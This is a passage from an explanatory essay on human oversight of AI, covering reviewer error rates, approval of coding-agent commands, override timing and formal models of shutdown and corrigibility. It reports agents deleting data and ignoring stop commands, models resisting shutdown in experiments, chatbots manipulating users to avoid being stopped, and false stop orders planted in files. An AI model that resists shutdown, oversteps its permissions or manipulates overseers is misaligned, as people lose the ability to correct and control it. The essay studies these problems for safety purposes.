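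Reliability makes this worse, because an operator who seldom has to take over gets even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. But an employer is likely to see that success as a reason to cut the training budget.

Psychologists later used the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which the caseworker misses a problem because the system hasn't flagged it, and errors of commission, in which she follows the system despite evidence against it. She commits the second kind if she lets a refusal for "no rental contract" stand when the contract is in front of her. Sterz and colleagues point out that it can be rational to monitor a reliable system less closely, since there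 is usually something more useful to do. If 3% of the AI system's decisions are wrong, a caseworker who handles 46 a day will see one or two wrong decisions and be right to trust the rest.

### Learning when to trust a score

Even alert people may not know when a machine is wrong. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested this with a tool that predicted whether criminal defendants would miss a court date or be rearrested if released before trial. They built it from the records of 47,141 released defendants, about 30% of whom had done one or both. The tool was mediocre but typical of those in American courts. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, it ranked the first as riskier about two times in three.

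Green and Chen then recruited people online, 554 of whom passed their checks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10%, with a bonus for accuracy. A randomly chosen half also saw the tool's prediction.

People who saw the tool's predictions still did worse than the tool, so they would have earned more by copying it. The more confident they were in their performance, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. Their use of the tool was also racially biased. Its advice to raise an estimate influenced them 25.9% more strongly when the defendant was black, and they were 36.4% more likely to go above the tool's figure for black defendants than for white ones.

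Green and Chen ran a second set of experiments that year, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the score. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate than they were without help. But a supervisor needs to rely on a tool more when it performs well and less when it performs badly, and people did not do this in any version.

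The participants were members of the public rather than judges, and they were predicting something that nobody could look up. A caseworker who doubts a refusal, by contrast, can look in the file for the missing payslip. The experiments are therefore better evidence about supervising forecasts than about supervising decisions that someone can check.

Real judges have sometimes ignored a tool's advice, though not necessarily in error. Kentucky required its judges in 2011 to consult a risk tool before deciding on pretrial release. According to research that Green and Chen cite, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share released that way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level.

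### When objections do more harm than good

A supervisor can miss a wrong decision or object to a right one. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, accounts for both errors together, and Gaube and colleagues recommend it for understanding monitoring.

Suppose the AI system decides a batch of 1,000 claims and gets 3% wrong. A supervisor reads every claim, catches 60% of the wrong decisions and objects to 5% of the right ones. If every objection flips the decision, from pay to refuse or the other way round, she corrects 0.6 × 30 = 18 wrong decisions but reverses 0.05 × 970 = 48.5 right ones. Her review therefore raises the number of mistakes from 30 to about 61.

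To break even, she would have to spoil no more than the 18 she mends. Her false-alarm rate F, the share of right decisions she objects to, would have to satisfy 970 × F = 18, which gives about 1.9%. In general, if a share p of the decisions is wrong and she catches a share H of those, her objections reduce the number of mistakes only if

F < H × p / (1 − p)

Even a supervisor who caught every wrong decision in this batch would have to limit objections to 3.1% of the right ones. If the supplier improved the system until just 1% of its decisions were wrong, the limit for a supervisor who catches 60% of the wrong ones would drop to 0.6%. The supervisor therefore has to judge more accurately as the system improves, much as Bainbridge thought.

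The result depends heavily on the assumption that every objection flips the decision. Suppose an objection instead sends the claim to a colleague who decides 90% of these claims correctly. The colleague then reads 66 or 67 extra files, corrects about 16 wrong decisions and makes about five right ones wrong. To correct as many decisions as they make wrong, the colleague needs to be right about 73% of the time.

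The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 1,000 decisions were all refusals, and refusing an eligible person was three times as bad as paying an ineligible one, the 18 mistakes the supervisor corrected would count as 54 and outweigh the 49 the supervisor introduced. The break-even rate would then be about 5.6%, just above the supervisor's 5%.

A supervisor may also catch fewer errors because she objects less often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which models overseers that accept or reject recommendations, separates sensitivity from criterion. Sensitivity is how different right and wrong decisions look to her. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem she wants before she objects. If she wants less evidence, she catches more errors even though she is no better at recognising them.

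The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For this supervisor, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. The table shows what happens if she changes her criterion but keeps the same sensitivity, and if her sensitivity improves. It assumes that the evidence for right and wrong decisions follows two bell curves of equal width.

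| Supervisor | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions objected to | Mended | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 60% | 5% | 18 | 49 |
| Same sensitivity, more cautious | 33% | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Same sensitivity, best criterion | 19% | 0.3% | 6 | 3 |
| Higher sensitivity (d′ about 2.6) | 60% | 1% | 18 | 10 |

The best criterion comes from a standard formula, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people who check AI-assisted work. She should object only when the evidence in front of her is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one, where

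β = (share right / share wrong) × (stakes of a right decision / stakes of a wrong one)

The stakes are what she gains by treating that kind of decision correctly plus what she loses by treating it incorrectly. With equal stakes, β is 970/30, or about 32, so she should keep quiet about most of her doubts. At her present sensitivity, she can improve the batch by at most about three decisions, and 24 wrong ones still go through. She would object to about eight claims in 1,000, and a manager who saw that figure might accuse her of rubber-stamping.

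### A thousand people and one dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits programs and runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them, since nearly all the commands may be harmless. To find out whether users are reading, someone has to slip in a command they should refuse.

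Anthropic had a research firm test whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that judges whether each command is safe blocked 89% of the same commands.

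The testers added very little to the classifier, catching six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

Anthropic was announcing that the classifier would replace permission requests as the default for many customers, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and may have cared less about the damage. Those who had already clicked through 50 requests may also have been hastier to begin with. Anthropic did not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the 89% reflects good judgement rather than a low threshold for blocking. Still, even if people on real projects refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers' 13.6%, they would approve most of them.

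Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, but they also arrive less often and concern something the user has an opinion about. A person who rejects a plan controls the task at a higher level than one who refuses a command, and seems more likely to be paying attention.

### From approving to interrupting

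Users had begun to abandon step-by-step approval before Anthropic changed the default. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn here is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

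Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, beginners have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasized that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the figures. Interruptions nearly doubled, from about five to about nine per hundred turns, but about 91 turns in a hundred still ran without one.

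The number of interruptions is also weak evidence of whether they come at the right moments. Anthropic's own model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Many interruptions are therefore ordinary steering or impatience rather than a response to a dangerous mistake. The comparison between beginners and veterans is also weaker because people who disliked working this way may have quit long before their 750th session.

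Whether users lose control in this shift depends on what they controlled before. Someone who approved every command could in principle have stopped each one. If she was approving them as the paid testers did, she gives up very little control by turning the requests off. If she then spends the time reading the plan and testing the finished program, her control over the task changes form, and she may even gain some control over the result.

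A supervisor loses some control over individual actions, because she can interrupt one only if she is watching. The longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. This matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared to be irreversible. But if the irreversible ones were spread randomly, a task of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one.

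An agent can help a supervisor notice problems by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not be asking the right questions or asking at the right moments. An agent asks when it recognises that it is uncertain, so its questions don't help a supervisor catch the mistakes it makes confidently.

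The new default goes further and has the classifier approve actions instead of the user. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the figures suggest that replacing a tired approver with a program can reduce harm. This doesn't make the user a better supervisor, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

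### Checking as a job

For someone who checks AI output all day, the quality of the job matters too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each group of three had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test individually, which put them back in the role of operator without enough time to do it. They found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

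*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course over a three-month lecture period. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each week the tutors read anonymous conversation logs and commented on at least five of them. The assistant had 2,493 interactions, far more than the tutors could study closely.

The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and above all they couldn't tell whether it achieved anything. One called it time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting them affect students, so the researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once, in week nine. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the tutors had very little causal power for most of the study, which seems to have reduced their motivation.

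The tutors also had no shared idea of what counted as a mistake. One tutor criticised something in one conversation, took the opposite view in another, and noticed the inconsistency. This undermines any attempt to measure how well people detect errors, because the share they catch depends on what counts as an error. A screen can show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team has to decide what a good answer is.

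The researchers added six features to the software in week nine. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. Feedback on their comments helped somewhat, though they wanted more of it and sooner. They still had doubts about whether the work mattered. Eight tutors used the new software for three weeks, which is too little to establish much, and the study did not measure whether they found more errors. But it offers a plausible account of how people who start with fitting intentions gradually lose them.

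### What could make supervisors better

Despite these difficulties, operators do sometimes catch the errors of automated systems. Sterz and colleagues cite such cases, along with research on ways to help operators, though the benefits have been inconsistent. Practice with a system's mistakes before starting the job can help people find them later. People are also less swayed by a machine's answer if they have to think about the case themselves first, although they like the system less. For example, a caseworker could write down her own decision before seeing the AI's. The office would get a more independent opinion but lose much of the time it bought the system to save.

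Seemingly obvious ways to help people judge an AI system's output may not work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is far from trivial.

The experiment with the dangerous command gives some support for limiting workload, since testers did worse after 50 requests. But rest alone wouldn't be enough, because even early in a session they missed about five in six dangerous commands. Asking people fewer, better-chosen questions may help more.

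The signal detection example shows why. Suppose a checking program picks out 100 of the 1,000 decisions, including 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The supervisor still catches 60% of the wrong decisions she reads and objects to 5% of the right ones. She now corrects 12 decisions and spoils four, compared with 18 and 49 when she read all 1,000. The right decisions in this selection will probably look odder than average, so she may object to more of them, but her false-alarm rate would have to triple to 15% before she spoiled as many decisions as she corrected.

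However, ten wrong decisions never reach her. If the checking program has the same trouble with foreign birth certificates as the AI system, those ten may all affect the same group of claimants. Reviewing a small random sample of the other 900 would give her some chance of discovering this.

The office can test such arrangements with planted errors, as Anthropic's research firm did, as long as it removes them before they affect anyone. A few planted errors reveal little. If a caseworker finds all four errors in a test, her catch rate is 100% and the formula for d′ gives infinite sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of errors, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. It also advises estimating sensitivity across several tests. The office should run some of these tests late in the afternoon,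 after she has read forty files.

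## When an override gives real control

A caseworker who notices a wrong refusal still has to do something about it. An override is any human act that stops, changes or reverses what a system would do or has done. The office may offer her several kinds of override, and each depends on different conditions to work.

### Five kinds of override

The caseworker might be able to switch off the whole AI system, veto one refusal before it takes effect, change the refusal into a payment, take over and decide claims by hand, or reverse a refusal after the letter has gone out.

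| Override | Warning must come | Authority she needs | What she falls back on | Effects to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Before its next harmful act | To halt all its work | Claims can safely wait, or others can decide them | Whatever it has already done |
| Veto a decision | Before it takes effect | To block that decision | The claim can wait undecided | None |
| Change a decision | Before it takes effect | To decide the claim herself | Her own decision | None |
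| Take over | Early enough to grasp the situation | To run the process | Her ability to do the work | Whatever the system has already done |
| Reverse a decision | Before its effects become permanent | To reopen the case | The earlier situation, restored | All of them |

A missing condition can go unnoticed until someone needs the override. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going afterwards. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, says that an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it.

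Approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorized it. If the office sends a claimant's medical file to her landlord and he reads it, the disclosure can't be undone, whether or not a manager signed the letter. Reviewing an action afterwards doesn't reverse it either. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) lists five modes of human authority over a robot: approving every action, approving only risky ones, interrupting, taking over, and reviewing afterwards. Someone who can only review afterwards can find mistakes but has no override.

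*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into twelve kinds of failure, three of which are failed overrides. A coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, before anyone could step in. Another agent began deleting a user's email in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. A third, which was supposed to clear one project's temporary files, erased an entire section of a disk with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Public reports can't establish how common such failures are, but these three show that a user can lack the time to intervene, a stop command that works, or a way to undo the damage.

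### The time condition

An override that prevents harm has to satisfy a simple inequality:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm arrives

Both times start when the problem first becomes visible. If a user checks her agent's work every ten minutes, a problem will go unnoticed for five minutes on average, so she would have lost the database in the nine-second case even if she could decide and act instantly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might fail when agents take irreversible actions or work faster than people can follow.

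Designers can shorten the time a person needs to intervene or lengthen the time before harm occurs. An alarm helps people notice a problem sooner, and a clear stop button helps them act faster. A 24-hour hold on refusals, as in arrangement C, delays the harm, as does a recycle bin for deleted files. Delays are often the better remedy because they don't require people to react faster. But they don't help when the harm comes from outside the system and can't be postponed, as on a motorway.

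### Taking over a car

Researchers have measured this problem most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves under some conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It measures takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites a meta-analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds.

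The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' warning, which some researchers consider too short, and recommendations range from five to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time. In the studies they could compare, the recommended warnings left an average buffer of six seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the warning was for what the driver did after touching the controls.

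*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites meta-analyses showing that for each extra second of warning, drivers generally take only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over, so most of the added time is left as a margin. But if a takeover request comes very early, drivers may think it's a false alarm and ignore it.

A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by grabbing the wheel within two seconds and swerving into a lane she hasn't checked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that the quality of a takeover also depends on mental load and on how well the driver understands the situation. It adds that in cars whose drivers must supervise throughout, many interventions happen without a request from the car. Those drivers have to notice the problem themselves, and a response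 time measured from an alarm doesn't include the time this takes.

Most of these experiments took place in simulators. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds, perhaps because those drivers were watching the road more closely. Driving is also an easy case in one respect, since a driver who looks up can see most of what she needs. Someone who takes over a half-finished programming task from an agent may need an hour to find out what the agent has done. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover convey the current state, the hazard, the available actions and the time left. It also recommends that systems record who is in charge at each moment, because otherwise the person and the machine may each wait for the other to act.

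### More decisions than anyone can read

The time condition applies to a whole workload as well as to a single decision. Suppose a smaller office has an AI system that makes 400 decisions a day, each of which takes effect the next morning unless a reviewer vetoes it. Reading one properly takes three minutes, so reading them all takes 20 hours. The office has two reviewers who can each read for seven hours a day, so together they can read 280 decisions. The other 120 take effect unread, so the reviewers have no real control over them.

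The office could truthfully tell any one claimant that a reviewer had the power to veto her refusal, even though the reviewers couldn't consider all 400 refusals. If the reviewers work through the list in order, the same group may go without review every day, such as claimants whose claims arrive in the afternoon.

A later deadline barely helps. If the reviewers had five working days to veto each decision, they would still fall behind by 120 decisions a day, and after about twelve days new decisions would again take effect before anyone read them. To keep up, they would have to spend 2.1 minutes on each decision instead of three. With a third reviewer, they could read 420 decisions a day, which is just enough for an ordinary day but too few for a busy one. The office could also choose which 280 decisions to read, and if it chose well, the reviewers might catch most of the serious mistakes,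 but it should then stop describing the other 120 as subject to human veto.

### The shutdown problem

So far the system has stopped when someone pressed the button in time, but a capable system might not. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a system that pursues its goal competently may have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

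In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for a system that accepts correction. Such a system tolerates or helps people's attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. Their shutdown problem is a chain of five events:

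D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The system first makes a decision, D₁, that may influence the person. The person then either asks it to shut down (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1). The system chooses a response, D₂, and either shuts down (S = 0) or keeps going. U is how good the result is for the person, with zero as neutral.

Their running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It can manipulate the user at D₁ so that she doesn't ask to stop, or ignore her request at D₂, for example by opening a new chat window. Suppose half of all users gain 1 from the conversation, the other half lose 1, and everyone gets 0 once it ends. A chatbot that neither manipulates nor disobeys has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. One that keeps everybody talking has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

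Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. Below, I stands for what the person knows when she decides whether to ask the system to shut down, E for an expected value, and U₀ for the result if it does.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person asks the system to shut down, it certainly does, along with any other systems it has created.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then H = 0. The person asks whenever, on what she knows, letting the system continue is worse than stopping it.
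- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down leaves the person no worse off than the neutral level.

The "do" in the first condition means that we imagine setting the request by hand, even in situations where the person would never have made it. Vigilance is a requirement on the system as well as the person, because the system has to ensure it by not deceiving her or hiding what she needs to know.

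### Why the three conditions are enough

If all three conditions hold, the expected result can't be negative. The proof divides the situations the person might face into two groups. In some, her information implies that continuing is worse than stopping. Because she is vigilant she asks the system to stop, and because it is obedient it does, so the result is the same as the result of stopping. In all the others, continuing is at least as good as stopping, by definition. The result is therefore never worse on average than if the system had always shut down:

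E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0

The second inequality is simply the caution condition.

An invented example shows what each condition contributes. On 80% of days, a benefits system works normally, and letting it run is worth +5. On the other 20%, a faulty update makes it refuse eligible people, and letting it run is worth −30. If it stops, caseworkers decide the claims by hand, which is worth 0.

| Case | Normal day | Faulty day | Expected result |
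|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold, and the supervisor can recognise a faulty day | +5 | 0 | +4 |
| She never asks, or the system ignores her | +5 | −30 | −2 |
| She can't tell the days apart, so she always asks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The caseworkers have left, so stopping is worth −40 | +5 | −30 | −2 |

In the third row, the supervisor lacks the information to recognise a faulty day and has to judge by the average of −2, so vigilance requires her to keep the system off permanently. This satisfies all three conditions but makes the system useless. In the last row, the supervisor is vigilant and the system would obey her, but she has no reason to stop it, because even on a faulty day stopping is worse than continuing. Carey and Everitt include caution to prevent a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable in this way.

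The guarantee concerns an average, so individual claimants can still suffer badly. It also promises only a non-negative result, a low standard that even the chatbot that never lets anyone leave just meets. The theorem doesn't show how to build such a system. Checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the person, and a designer who knew that exactly would have much less need for a stop button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this difficulty and suggest approximations, such as training systems to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

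### Stopping without being told

Constant supervision is often impractical, so a system that could stop at the right time without being told would be convenient. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown aligned" if, whether or not the person asks, it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for her, given what she can observe. If the system is also cautious, the same proof applies, so the expected result is again non-negative.

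Their example is a chatbot that manipulates each user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks. Users who dislike the conversation get out of it, and users who enjoy it carry on. All of them get the outcome they want, but nobody would say that they control the chatbot.

Carey and Everitt make this intuition precise by asking what would happen if the person's wishes changed. If a user came to care only that the chatbot did as she asked, the inverting chatbot would fail her every time, while an obedient one would adapt. They prove that obedient systems that ensure vigilance, and only those, pass this test for every change of wishes that leaves the person vigilant, so shutdown alignment isn't enough.

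A system that stops by itself is therefore a safety device, like a lift that halts when its cable goes slack. The passengers are safer, but the engineers control when it stops, provided they chose the condition and can still change it. This difference between safety and control matters most when a system is confident about what people want. It matters less when the system is unsure, because Carey and Everitt show that, under some further assumptions, such a system can reliably stop at the right times only by letting people give informed instructions and following them.

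The case for automatic stops is still good, because human shutdown works only if people judge correctly when to use it and then act on that judgement. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) doubts that people can be relied on to do either, since they may be tempted to keep enjoying the system's benefits. He discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, and arranging its surroundings so that any dangerous new ability would also let it reach its own off switch. This might protect people who had failed to be vigilant, but it wouldn't give them control over anything else the system did.

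### The price of obedience

Later work has examined what is lost when an assistant obeys. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that has exactly the same goals as its user but different information. In one example, the user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code for deleting the files is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

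| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An assistant with entirely good intentions can therefore have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational user.

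Letting the assistant tell the user which code it has would fix this problem, because she could then decide every case herself, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a system with five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task. Nayebi proves that such a system waits for permission even where one that only maximised its expected reward would not. He also proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. A system can obey every order to stop and still do harm because nobody gives the order, or do good while refusing to be corrected.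 To guarantee a good result, he too has to assume a vigilant person and a harmless shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this priority may not be worth the loss in performance, because technical solutions to the problem reduce performance heavily. Thorstad restates the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may vary. For arguments about human extinction, the relevant circumstances are those in which continuing would cause a catastrophe. A system that cared at all about human welfare would then have its own reasons to stop, so in his view a general tendency towards self-preservation doesn't show that it would resist. That is a fair objection to inferring catastrophe from the coffee robot. An office that wants to halt a faulty update needs a more modest kind of obedience, which researchers can test for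 directly.

### Do AI agents stop when told?

In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models still managed to answer further questions between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but the third, Grok 4, remained at 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining to three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from conflicting or unclear instructions.

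A larger and more recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted explicit requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tasks, 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers and 3.6% in a set of command-line tasks. The worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply with 11.7% of requests in the command-line tasks.

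Some models confirmed that the order was authentic and still carried on, often to finish their work. One model, ordered to stop because it was near its spending limit, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Such cases were rare, but an obedience condition that requires certainty is not met if any occur.

Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of the command-line trials when it couldn't verify the order's signature, and in none when it could. The researchers also hid false stop orders in files that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed only one. An agent that stops for anyone gives control to anyone who can write to it, so the agent has to be able to check the authority behind an override.

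All these trials depended on the model's response. Cutting the power stops the model regardless of its response, but doesn't stop work it has passed to other systems that keep running.

### An override that nobody uses

A two-year record without a veto may mean that the AI system has made no serious mistakes, that the staff have stopped reading its decisions, or that the veto button never worked.

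An unused override can still give control. A president can shape the law without ever vetoing a bill if parliament knows what she would reject and drafts its bills accordingly. An override gives people this kind of control over an AI system only if the system's design or training makes its behaviour depend on what they would reject.

In the model in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent either acts or asks at each step, and a person either trusts it or oversees it. In a simulated grid with pools of lava, the agent learned to ask when it came near the lava, and the person learned to step in there and trust it elsewhere. The agent never entered the lava, although the person corrected it by choosing at random among the moves that avoided the lava. Overman and Bayati also prove that, if both sides share a suitable reward, some safe arrangement uses the least oversight possible.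 In that case, few interventions are a sign that the arrangement works. However, the person in this model can't override an agent that acts without asking, so her control depends on the agent asking at the right moments.

The same lack of overrides could have a worse explanation. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes "a veto preserved in form but never exercisable in force". An AI system could leave people's formal powers intact but keep them from ever using those powers, either by influencing them or by making itself too necessary to overrule. The office whose caseworkers have all left is close to this position, even without any scheming by the AI system.

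Carey and Everitt's definitions separate these cases. Their weaker form of obedience requires only that the system never ignore a request someone actually makes. If nobody makes one, every system passes, including one whose stop button isn't connected to anything. The stricter condition requires that the system would obey if someone did make a request. An unused override gives control if the system meets that condition and the person would use the override when she should.

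Past records can't settle either question, but drills can help. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long people take to acknowledge a handover, how long they then need to reach competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. One successful drill proves little, because a stop mechanism that fails one time in twenty would still pass 60 drills in a row about 5% of the time, and an agent that recognises a drill may behave better than usual.

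The most informative drill for the benefits office would be to switch the AI system off for an ordinary working day and decide that day's 460 claims by hand. If the system stops at once and the staff decide only 90 claims, the stop button works but the caution condition probably fails.

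## Controlling what one does not operate

On most days nobody switches the AI system off. In arrangement E, about 460 decisions take effect without anyone in the office making them individually. Whether someone still controls these decisions matters because people usually think it fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had some control over it. If nobody had enough control, the result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) defines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

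Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what kind of control would prevent such gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it refers to the demand that people keep enough control over a system to answer for what it does. Being present isn't enough, since a person's job may consist of pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a difference may lack meaningful control if she misjudges what the system can do or can't respond properly under pressure.

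### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has causes. If responsibility required a special human power to act independently of causes, as some philosophers believe, people might lose it as soon as they handed a decision to a machine.

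On this theory, a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a fair range of circumstances it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic man who sees an injured person in the street may know that he ought to go out and help, but his fear stops him, so he lacks guidance control. The process must also be the person's own, which requires her to have taken responsibility for it. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the process isn't her own because somebody else put it there.

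Guidance control is different from the power to change the outcome. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, a pupil turns a corner in a driving-school car. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have made the car turn if she hadn't. She guided the car, even though it would have turned whatever she did. The instructor had the power to decide where it went but didn't use it. A caseworker who has a veto but doesn't use it is in the instructor's position.

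Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by counting the machine as part of the process through which people act. Some philosophers hold that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's thinking. By the same reasoning, the software that applies a manager's rules is part of the process she uses to decide claims. She could then have guidance control over decisions she never sees, if the whole process meets adapted versions of the two conditions.

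### Tracking

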